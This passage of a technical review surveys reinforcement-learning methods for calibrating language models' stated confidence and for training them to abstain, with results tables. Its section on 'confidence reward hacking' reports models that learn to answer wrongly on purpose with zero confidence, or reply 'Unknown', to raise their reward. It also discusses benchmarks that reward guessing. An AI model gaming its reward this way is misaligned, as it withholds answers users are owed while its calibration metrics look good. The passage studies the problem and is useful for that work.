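| Qwen3-8B, Big-Math | Lee and Lee | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, Big-Math | Lee and Lee | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |

This is probably because RLVR raises accuracy on the training subject while confidence stays near its maximum, so the gap between them shrinks even though the model has learned nothing about its uncertainty. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) saw this clearly with Qwen3-8B in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. Training on mathematics raised the model's accuracy from 44% to 71%, and ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.20. Outside the training subject, accuracy may not rise. It fell by 4 to 5 points in both of Lee and Lee's out-of-domain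 comparisons, and the models became more overconfident.

The effect isn't universal. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, RLVR changed its ECE by no more than 0.02 on either kind of test. The way they measured confidence may also exaggerate the harm. RLVR doesn't train a model to state its confidence, so they added a request for a number after its answer, and the model may have responded badly to this unfamiliar prompt.

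### Mathematics, and some less favorable results

On mathematics, RLCR was again nearly as accurate as RLVR (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier reached the same ECE and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. But on other subjects the classifier's ECE rose to 0.33, compared with 0.25 for RLCR. A developer who needs confidence scores only for mathematics might reasonably prefer the classifier.

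The mathematics-trained RLCR model also got slightly fewer out-of-domain questions right than the RLVR model, 50.9% against 52.5%, though both beat the base model's 47.8%. The RLCR model's analyses of its uncertainty on mathematics had been generic, so Damani and colleagues trained a variant with a supervised warm-up on 500 more specific analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the best calibration, with an out-of-domain ECE of 0.18, but its out-of-domain accuracy fell to 43.8%.

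In its outputs, the model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, as if every question were a mathematics problem. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit rather than lost knowledge, but a user who didn't know about the habit would still have received the wrong answers.

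Other researchers have found larger drops in accuracy with RLCR itself. In Lee and Lee's experiments, its accuracy on mathematics was 2 points below RLVR's for Qwen2.5-7B and more than 7 points below for Llama-8B (52.1% against 59.5%). The weaker incentive to improve on hard questions could be part of the reason, though neither paper tests this.

A model trained with RLCR can also give inconsistent confidence scores to different answers. Suppose it answers the same question several times, sometimes saying "Oslo" with 80% confidence and sometimes "Bergen" with 70%. Only one can be right, so at least one of the scores is too high. Damani and colleagues checked for this by averaging the confidence given to each distinct answer and adding up the averages. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. Out of domain they often exceeded 100%, although by less than the RLVR model's totals did. The reward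 scores each rollout separately, so it doesn't require the confidence scores of different answers to be consistent.

### The reward and the written analysis

Unlike RLVR, RLCR rewards accurate confidence and has the model write about its uncertainty before stating a confidence score. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested each model trained on HotpotQA with and without the written analysis.

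| | HotpotQA ECE | Other ECE | Tokens per HotpotQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking an RLVR model to reflect on its uncertainty helps a little but more than doubles the length of its output, while the RLCR model stays fairly well calibrated even when it skips the uncertainty analysis. However, the RLCR model wrote these analyses throughout its training. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can save tokens by leaving them out after training, but it doesn't show that training would work equally well without them.

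The researchers also tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained classifiers of three sizes to predict whether an answer was correct, using either the RLVR model's outputs or the RLCR model's outputs with the stated confidence removed. The two smaller classifiers did better with the RLCR outputs, but the 7-billion-parameter one did about equally well with either. The analyses apparently point out weaknesses in the solution that a larger model can find without them.

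Learning to answer and to judge those answers at the same time also matters. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with RLVR and applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence, leaving its answers alone. On HotpotQA, the model's ECE was fairly good at 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. It had learned roughly how often it was right overall, but little about which answers to doubt. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLVR may leave a model's outputs too uniform for later training to work well.

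### Using confidence to choose among answers

Stated confidence can also improve accuracy when a developer has the model answer a question several times. Majority voting picks the most frequent answer, while confidence-weighted voting picks the answer with the highest total confidence. If three attempts give one answer with 30% confidence each and two give another with 80% each, the first answer wins the majority vote by three to two, but the second wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.9.

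Weighted voting needs no extra reward model, and for the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA, it was more accurate on average over seven test sets than either majority voting or picking the single most confident answer. Damani and colleagues also tried keeping the answer fixed and averaging the confidence from several analyses of it, but this improved the Brier score only modestly because the confidence values rarely differed much.

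*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports no such benefit. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with RLCR on mathematics, weighting votes by confidence gave slightly lower accuracy than majority voting (67.5% against 68.3%). Weighting helps only if the model tends to give good answers higher confidence than bad answers to the same question.

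### The same few numbers

One obstacle is that models trained with RLCR tend to use only a few confidence levels. When *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tracked Qwen3-8B during RLCR training, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model shifted between a few high values, which made its average confidence more accurate without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

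The paper traces this to how the training updates work. If the model writes confidence level i with probability πᵢ, the push towards writing it more often is

πᵢ × (expected score of level i − average expected score)

Training reinforces a confidence level that the model writes 1% of the time one-fiftieth as strongly as an equally good level that it writes half the time.

The paper's supervised stage therefore spreads out the confidence levels before reinforcement learning starts. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of the question's success rate and that answer's outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The stage uses equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. For wrong answers, it trains the model to state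 the target confidence but not to reproduce the reasoning. Starting RLCR from this model cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and slightly raised accuracy on both.

Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. They reserve two tokens, H for high and L for low, and read the confidence from the probabilities the model gives them:

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

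This value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the model's weights, so training can reduce its squared error directly instead of relying on the model to write a better number by chance. In the mathematics experiments, RLCR offered 15 usable cut-offs for accepting or rejecting answers, while the two-token method offered 372. Of the half of answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right with the two-token method, compared with 95.2% with RLCR. Part of that difference comes from the two-token method's higher overall accuracy, since it also changes how the model learns from its answers. The finer scale would matter most to a company that wants to send, say, the least certain tenth of the model's answers to a human reviewer.

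### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and RLCR rewards it for high confidence when it does. Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, therefore has the model state two confidence levels, one for its answer (c) and one for its reasoning (r). The reward is the RLCR reward minus an extra penalty:

- for a right answer, λ₁(c − r)²
- for a wrong answer, λ₂r²

The first penalty keeps the two levels close together, and the second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

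RL-ARC improves on RLCR in all three models trained on Big-Math. Out-of-domain ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.28 to 0.19 for Llama-8B. RL-ARC also recovered much of the accuracy that RLCR had lost on mathematics. With Llama-8B it reached 56.7%, compared with 59.5% for RLVR.

However, with the extra penalties, a model no longer maximizes its reward by reporting its true confidence. It can reduce both penalties by lowering its two confidence levels together. If both weights are 0.5, for example, the formula implies that a model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest reward by claiming about 63%. Lowering confidence in general helps on unfamiliar subjects, where these models are overconfident, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from a better ability to tell which answers are wrong.

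Lee and Lee's ablation for Qwen2.5-7B fits this reading. Used alone, the penalty on wrong answers gave the lowest out-of-domain ECE, 0.15, but its AUROC was 0.53, slightly below the 0.54 for plain RLCR. Used alone, the penalty on right answers left ECE at 0.21 and raised accuracy from 46.0% to 47.5%. So the penalty on wrong answers mostly lowers overconfidence, while the penalty on right answers mostly protects accuracy.

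Wang and colleagues look inside the reasoning instead of asking the model to grade it. Their method, reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM), cuts a rollout short at several points and makes the model answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning was by then. A small probe on the model's activations learns to predict this share, and its output serves as the confidence. The reward is

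R = R_answer + λ × (C₊ − C₋)

R_answer is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. C₊ is the probe's average confidence at the points where the model would be right at least half the time, and C₋ is its average at the other points. If these are 0.75 and 0.35, the margin, C₊ − C₋, is 0.40. Averages of 0.50 and 0.10 would give the same margin, so the reward doesn't teach the model to match 75% confidence with being right 75% of the time. That match comes from the probe's own training on the measured shares of right answers.

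On five mathematics tests, RLCM had an average ECE of 0.091, against 0.130 for ordinary GRPO and 0.189 for RLCR, with accuracy between 61% and 62% for all three. The comparison with RLCR is not quite fair, because RLCR's confidence was a written number while the other two used probes. RLCR was better calibrated than RLCM on the easiest test, MATH-500 (an ECE of 0.065 against 0.133).

A more informative comparison kept the same kind of probe and changed only the reward. The table gives ECE on two years of the AIME competition.

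| Reward for confidence | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, final answer only | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Brier score, several points in the reasoning | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Margin, several points in the reasoning (RLCM) | 0.061 | 0.123 |

Most of the gain comes from scoring confidence during the reasoning, and the margin adds a smaller improvement. Weighting votes by the resulting confidence also raised RLCM's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%. Most of the extra computation is in training, where each cut requires several additional answers.

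### Targets from repeated sampling

All these rewards depend on whether one answer happened to be right, which is a noisy guide to the chance of being right. A model that deserves 70% confidence sees an outcome of 1 or 0 and never 0.7. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace the outcome with a smoother target. They sample several answers to a question from the original model and measure how widely the answers spread in meaning, using a form of entropy computed from the similarities between them. A logistic curve, fitted to questions with known answers, converts this spread into a probability of error, t. The model then earns

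R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

where u is the probability of error that it states. Here the plain difference does no harm, because t is a fixed number for each question and not a chance outcome. The best response is simply to match it, to within 5 percentage points.

Jenane and colleagues kept the answers fixed and trained only the uncertainty estimate, through a LoRA adapter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and other factual questions, and compared the reward that used entropy targets with one that used the Brier score alone. ECE on similar questions was 0.07 with the entropy targets and 0.16 with the Brier score. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it was 0.03 and 0.33. The trained model produces its estimate without repeated sampling.

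The advantage over the Brier reward is almost entirely in the level of confidence. The Brier reward ordered right and wrong answers just as well, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.82 on the factual questions and 0.67 for both on GSM8K. Part of the Brier reward's poor calibration could come from dividing rewards by their standard deviation, if Jenane and colleagues kept that step of GRPO. The resulting bias would affect chance outcomes much more than fixed targets. Their experiments cover only one model.

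Sampling doesn't detect errors that a model makes every time, so entropy targets teach the model to be confident in them. The outcome-based reward penalizes that confidence during training, though what the model learns doesn't always carry over to new subjects.

### Several answers at once

For some users, one answer with a confidence score is the wrong format. A doctor may want a list of possible diagnoses, each with its probability. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR so that the model reasons about K different answers in one rollout and gives each its own confidence. If zᵢ is 1 when answer i is right and 0 otherwise, the reward is

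R = Σ zᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − zᵢ)²

With K = 1, this is the RLCR reward. When only one answer can be right, a separate formatting reward requires the confidence levels to add up to no more than 100%. At least within one list, this rules out the kind of contradiction that RLCR allows between separate rollouts.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers in one response and compared it with an ordinary RLCR model sampled three times. On DDXPlus, a set of patient descriptions with several plausible diagnoses each, the score for correct diagnoses found rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The three answers together took 510 tokens instead of 1,378, because the model no longer repeated the same reasoning. But the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%, so the list is more useful to a doctor deciding which tests to order but worse for a patient who reads only the first line. On programming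 tasks there was no such trade-off, and the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%.

Calibration of the first answer improved on programming (ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37) and was excellent on diagnosis with either method (0.01 and 0.02). On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.13 to 0.31. Fewer than 30% of the lists for these questions contained the right answer, so the confidence levels in a typical list should have added up to well under 100%. The model strongly tended to make them add up to exactly 100%, as if one of its three answers had to be right, and it still did so after reinforcement learning.

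## Calibration rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR gives a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. A developer who cares a lot about calibration might double that penalty. On many questions, the model would then earn more by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence, which is called confidence reward hacking. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards encourage this and test what happens when models train on them.

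### When a deliberate error pays

A reward of this type has two parts, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

With the doubled Brier penalty, f(c) = 1 − 2(1 − c)² and g(c) = −2c². For any given answer, the model still does best by stating its true chance, c = p. It then earns

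p − 2p(1 − p)² − 2(1 − p)p² = p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. But the model can always give a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores g(0) = 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores -0.12 on average if it tries its best and reports its confidence honestly, so it does better by answering wrong on purpose and reporting zero confidence.

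If the Brier penalty has weight k, honest effort has an expected reward of p(1 − k(1 − p)), which is positive only when p is above 1 − 1/k. This threshold is zero at RLCR's weight of 1 and 75% at a weight of 4. With a logarithmic penalty of weight 1, f(c) = 1 + ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c), and the expected reward for honest effort is positive only when p is above about 65%.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Added log penalty | Deliberate error, zero confidence |
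|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

If the reward is only the negative Brier score, with no points for correct answers, a model that gives its best answer and accurately reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). A model that deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence gets the maximum reward, zero, on every question.

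### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that a model can't exploit in this way:

- Higher confidence increases the reward for a right answer and decreases it for a wrong one.
- For every p, stating c = p gives the highest expected reward, as with any proper scoring rule.
- The expected reward for an honest model increases with p, so it always pays to be right more often.

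The doubled Brier penalty meets the first two conditions but not the third. As p increases, the honest reward falls from 0 to −0.125 at p = 25%, then rises. Between 25% and 50%, giving up would raise a model's reward more than getting slightly better would.

The paper's main theorem reduces the three conditions to a simple test. In a weak form that allows ties, they hold exactly when there is a function w(c), never negative, such that

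f′(c) = (1 − c) w(c)

g′(c) = −c w(c)

f(0) ≥ g(0)

where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the two rewards change with confidence. If w(c) is always positive, the conditions hold strictly. The usual right-or-wrong reward has w(c) = 0 everywhere. It never pays for deliberate errors, but it gives no reason to be honest about confidence either.

Under the two equations, the model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence c equals p, the probability that its answer is right. Raising c slightly adds an amount proportional to 1 − c if the answer is right and subtracts an amount proportional to c if it is wrong. On average, the gain is proportional to p(1 − c) and the loss to (1 − p)c, so raising c increases the expected reward until c reaches p.

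The last line takes care of effort. The honest reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f only rises with confidence and g only falls, the difference between them is smallest at zero confidence, and it is enough to check there. Under the doubled Brier penalty, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one 0, so the test fails. Under RLCR both earn 0, so it passes with nothing to spare. A weight of 1 is therefore the heaviest Brier penalty a developer can safely use with a 1-point reward for being right. (A developer can also construct safe rewards by averaging over abstention thresholds.)

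A log penalty fails the test at any weight, because ln c has no lower limit as c approaches zero. In practice, though, the confidence scale can have a minimum above zero. Tan and colleagues' models write a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program converts to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. With a penalty weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a right answer at the lowest confidence level earns exactly 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less, so a model can no longer raise its reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

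### What the models learned to do

Tan and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After a short supervised stage to teach the output format, the model trained on one of four datasets, with eight rollouts per question and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. DeepMath contains difficult mathematics problems. The "reduced" version of HotpotQA withholds evidence as in the RLCR experiments. Easy questions come with both necessary texts, medium ones with one, and hard ones with neither. The table shows the percentage of right answers after training.

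| Reward | Big-Math | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Reduced, easy | Reduced, medium | Reduced, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 67.4 | 42.4 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 66.8 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 67.1 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Added log penalty | 63.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
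| Log score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model rewarded only for calibration lost its ability to answer. With the doubled Brier penalty, accuracy on the reduced HotpotQA questions was 16% lower on easy questions and 54% lower on hard ones than with the right-or-wrong reward, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. On DeepMath, the model gave up on all questions, and by the end of training some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

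The damage was worst on the datasets where the model was least accurate. Ordinary training brought accuracy to about 66% on Big-Math and HotpotQA, above both thresholds, but only to 42% on the other two datasets. Low accuracy doesn't fully explain the damage, however. On the hardest third of Big-Math, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got only 32% right, yet doubling the Brier penalty did almost no harm there. Training can reinforce giving up only after the model happens to try it and can distinguish the questions where it raises the reward.

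Some users would prefer "Unknown" to a wrong guess. But with an unsafe reward, the developer hasn't deliberately chosen when the model should stop trying. Under the added log penalty, a model gets a higher reward by discarding an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, and it might replace that answer with nonsense instead of "Unknown".

Calibration scores can also hide the problem. On the reduced HotpotQA questions, the model trained with the added log penalty got only 9.5% of answers right, but its ECE was 0.02 and its AUROC was 0.97. The RLCR model got 41.7% right, with an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.75. A deliberate error given with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and easy to tell from a right answer, so anyone comparing the models on ECE and AUROC alone would choose the log-penalty model. The average RLCR reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score, does reveal the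 failure, at 0.05 for the log-penalty model and 0.21 for the RLCR model.

Even accuracy can mislead a developer who compares the trained model only with the original. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the reduced HotpotQA questions rose from 31% to 37% with the doubled Brier penalty, but it rose to 44% with the right-or-wrong reward. A separate model that judged the responses found that Qwen3-4B declined to answer 53% of the hard questions under the doubled penalty, compared with 6% under the right-or-wrong reward.

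The RLCR model was in between, declining 25% of the hard questions, about as many as before training (27%). RLCR doesn't reward declining, but it gives little reward for trying when the chance of success is small. This probably explains why ordinary training removed most of the refusals and RLCR did not. Declining these questions is often reasonable, since both necessary texts are missing.

The thresholds don't predict every run. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, dropped to 30% on the reduced questions with the doubled Brier penalty but reached 42% with the added log penalty, even though the log penalty should be easier to exploit. The prompts may also have encouraged the behavior, since they told the models that the aim was to maximize their score. Tan and colleagues didn't test a prompt without that instruction.

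One Gemma run failed differently. Trained on the Brier score alone, the model got every question wrong, and its results imply that it stated a confidence of 5 out of 100 every time. A confidence of 0 is best for answers that are always wrong, but switching to it would have improved the reward by only about 0.003. The model may have got stuck because rollouts that are all wrong and state the same confidence get the same reward, so training can't favor one over another.

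### A safe reward that did badly

The Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It meets all three conditions. On three of the datasets, Qwen2.5-3B trained with the hybrid came within 2 percentage points of its accuracy with the right-or-wrong reward. On DeepMath, however, it got only 26% right, compared with 42% with the right-or-wrong reward.

Deliberate errors are an unlikely cause, because they would have left the wrong answers with confidence near zero and produced a high AUROC. Instead, the model's average confidence was 24% and its AUROC was 0.63. The formula suggests that the model learned slowly. At a given confidence c, a right answer gets −ln(1 − c) more reward than a wrong one under the hybrid, and 2c more under RLCR. At 20% confidence that is 0.22 against 0.40, so being right adds only about half as much reward under the hybrid.

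The model's initial overconfidence may have made this worse. Before reinforcement learning, it got 16% of the DeepMath questions right and stated 93% confidence on average. At that confidence, a wrong answer loses 1.7 points under the hybrid and 0.9 under RLCR. Training would have quickly pushed confidence down into the range where the hybrid gives the model little incentive to improve. But the result could also have come from an unlucky run, because Qwen3-4B reached 74% on DeepMath with the hybrid, slightly more than with RLCR (70%).

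### Leaning towards too much or too little confidence

Every strictly safe reward is highest when the model reports its true chance of being right. These rewards differ in how much they penalize a model that misjudges that chance. The table gives the expected loss for a model with a 70% chance of being right.

| Reward | States 50% | States 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
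| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The function w(c) determines the difference. For RLCR it is constant, so a 20-point error gets the same penalty whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. For the hybrid, w(c) = 1/(1 − c), which grows without limit as c approaches 100% and so penalizes overconfidence heavily. Tan and colleagues also define a family of "overconfidence" rewards in which w(c) is proportional to 1/(1 + kc). These put more weight on low confidence levels, so they penalize underconfidence more than overconfidence. As k increases, they move from RLCR towards the right-or-wrong reward. A mirror-image "underconfidence" family runs from RLCR to the hybrid.

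A developer could base this choice on how harmful mistakes would be, for example by using the hybrid where false confidence is dangerous. In the experiments, though, only the overconfident end of the range made a large difference. On the reduced HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 55 points with the right-or-wrong reward, 23 with Overconfidence-1000, 6 with RLCR and 5 with the hybrid. For Qwen3-4B, the gap was 15 points with RLCR and 18 with the hybrid, although the theory suggests the hybrid's should be smaller. Neither model became underconfident overall on these questions with any of the safe rewards.

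### Keeping the reward away from the answer

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) report good results with a reward that looks unsafe. If c is the model's confidence, the reward is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, with no extra points for being right. They limit c to between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite penalties, but a wrong answer with the lowest confidence still gets the highest possible reward. Tan and colleagues' models stopped answering correctly under almost the same reward.

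The difference lies in which tokens the reward applies to. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model writes an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward applies only to the tokens of that number, so training never directly reinforces a deliberate error. The same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, so the answers could still drift, but they hardly did. For Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, accuracy stayed at 63.1% while ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. In four other models, accuracy changed by less than 2 points.

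Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On everyday reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29.

This method trains a model's confidence without improving its answers. It may also work less well after ordinary reinforcement learning, as it did when Damani and colleagues trained only the confidence of an RLVR model.

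Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, train both abilities at once but keep their rewards separate. Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), gives each rollout two advantages. The tokens of the reasoning and answer receive one based on whether the answer is right, and the confidence tokens receive another based on

−|c − (λR̄ + (1 − λ)R)|

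R is 1 if this answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, R̄ is the share of right answers in the group, and the weight λ balances the two. The group average is a steadier estimate of the model's chance of being right, while the individual result helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Training does not apply the confidence reward to the answer tokens, so the model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose.

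Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five tests.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.25 |
| GRPO, written confidence | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 |
| DCPO without separate training | 57.3% | 0.26 |

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR. The last row is the strongest evidence for separating the two objectives, since combining them lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error. The comparison with RLCR is less clear, because GRPO also lost 3 points when the model had to write a confidence. On average, then, RLCR's reward accounts for only about 1 point of its apparent loss. The gap was larger on AIME 2024, where RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO with written confidence scored 40.0%, but that test has only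 30 problems.

Ma and colleagues explain the trade-off by proving that, in an overconfident model, updates that improve accuracy conflict with updates that improve calibration. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, making them more frequent also raises average confidence, which is already too high. However, they hold fixed the accuracy that confidence should match. In training, that accuracy also rises, which narrows the gap between the two. If the calibration loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, the rise in accuracy is always at least as large as the rise in average confidence, and the conflict disappears. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that any conflict is mild, since RLCR lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by less than 2 points on each of the four datasets.

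DCPO's confidence reward is based on the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target, which encourages exaggeration when the target depends on chance. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model gets a question right 70% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are right. The target is then 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. Stating 70% misses the target by an average of 21 percentage points, while stating 85% misses by only 15, so the model does best by overstating its confidence. Using the group average alone as the target would remove this incentive, but in Ma and colleagues' tests it raised ECE from 0.13 to 0.21.

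## Training a model to abstain below a stated level of confidence

With a confidence score, the user must decide whether an answer is safe to use. A developer can instead train the model to make that decision. When its chance of being right is too low, the model says "I don't know" or, if the request is unclear, asks the user to clarify. The right threshold depends on the use. Someone playing a quiz may want every guess, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want an answer only if it is at least 95% likely to be right.

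### Why models guess

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace hallucinations (plausible, confident falsehoods) to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, but some facts can't be inferred from any pattern, such as a birthday that appears in a single obituary. For a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the data contain no errors.

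Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most use the same scoring as the standard RLVR reward, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show how this affects rankings.

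| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. With a prompt stating that only right answers would count and that the models should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

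### The threshold rule

The remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let t be the confidence target, the chance of being right below which the model should abstain. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a model with a 60% chance of being right:

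| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.8 | 4 | −1.0 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

If a model follows this rule and judges its chances correctly, each answer it gives has a probability above t of being right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers should therefore be above t, often far above it.

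Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, as some exams do, so that one model can guess freely in one setting and be cautious in another. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then among the strongest models. All four abstained more when the penalty was higher. With a penalty of 1, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. The models responded to the instruction but were too confident to follow it well, which is a reason to train them on it.

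### One fixed penalty

The simplest method uses the same penalty for a wrong answer on every question. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and trains with GRPO. In a group with one wrong answer and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1, whereas a reward that only separated right answers from all other responses would give both an advantage of zero.

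They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions with the help of retrieved documents. Averaged over four tests, the model trained with a two-way reward got 52.2% of questions right and 47.7% wrong, and almost never abstained. The model trained with the three-way reward got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Per hundred questions, it gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. Of the answers it gave, 70% were right, compared with 52% for the model trained with the two-way reward.

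A penalty of 1 corresponds to a target of 50%, so right answers should outnumber wrong ones on any set of questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest test, whose questions require several steps, the model still guessed too often. It got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong with documents, and 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong without them.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to adapt the reward to each question's difficulty. They add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the rollouts that attempt the question. An abstention's advantage therefore rises by 0.5 when a quarter of the attempts are correct and falls by 0.5 when three quarters are. This strengthens the incentive to make the better choice but leaves the threshold at 50%, because the added term changes sign at p̂ = 0.5. The gains were modest. In one short training run on 656 questions, the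 method made better abstention decisions than the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets.

A developer can also move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r, and the rewards for right and wrong answers stay at +1 and −1, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right, p, is above (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four values of r on multiple-choice medical questions. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is clear.

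| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite-3.3-2B abstains | Qwen3-4B abstains |
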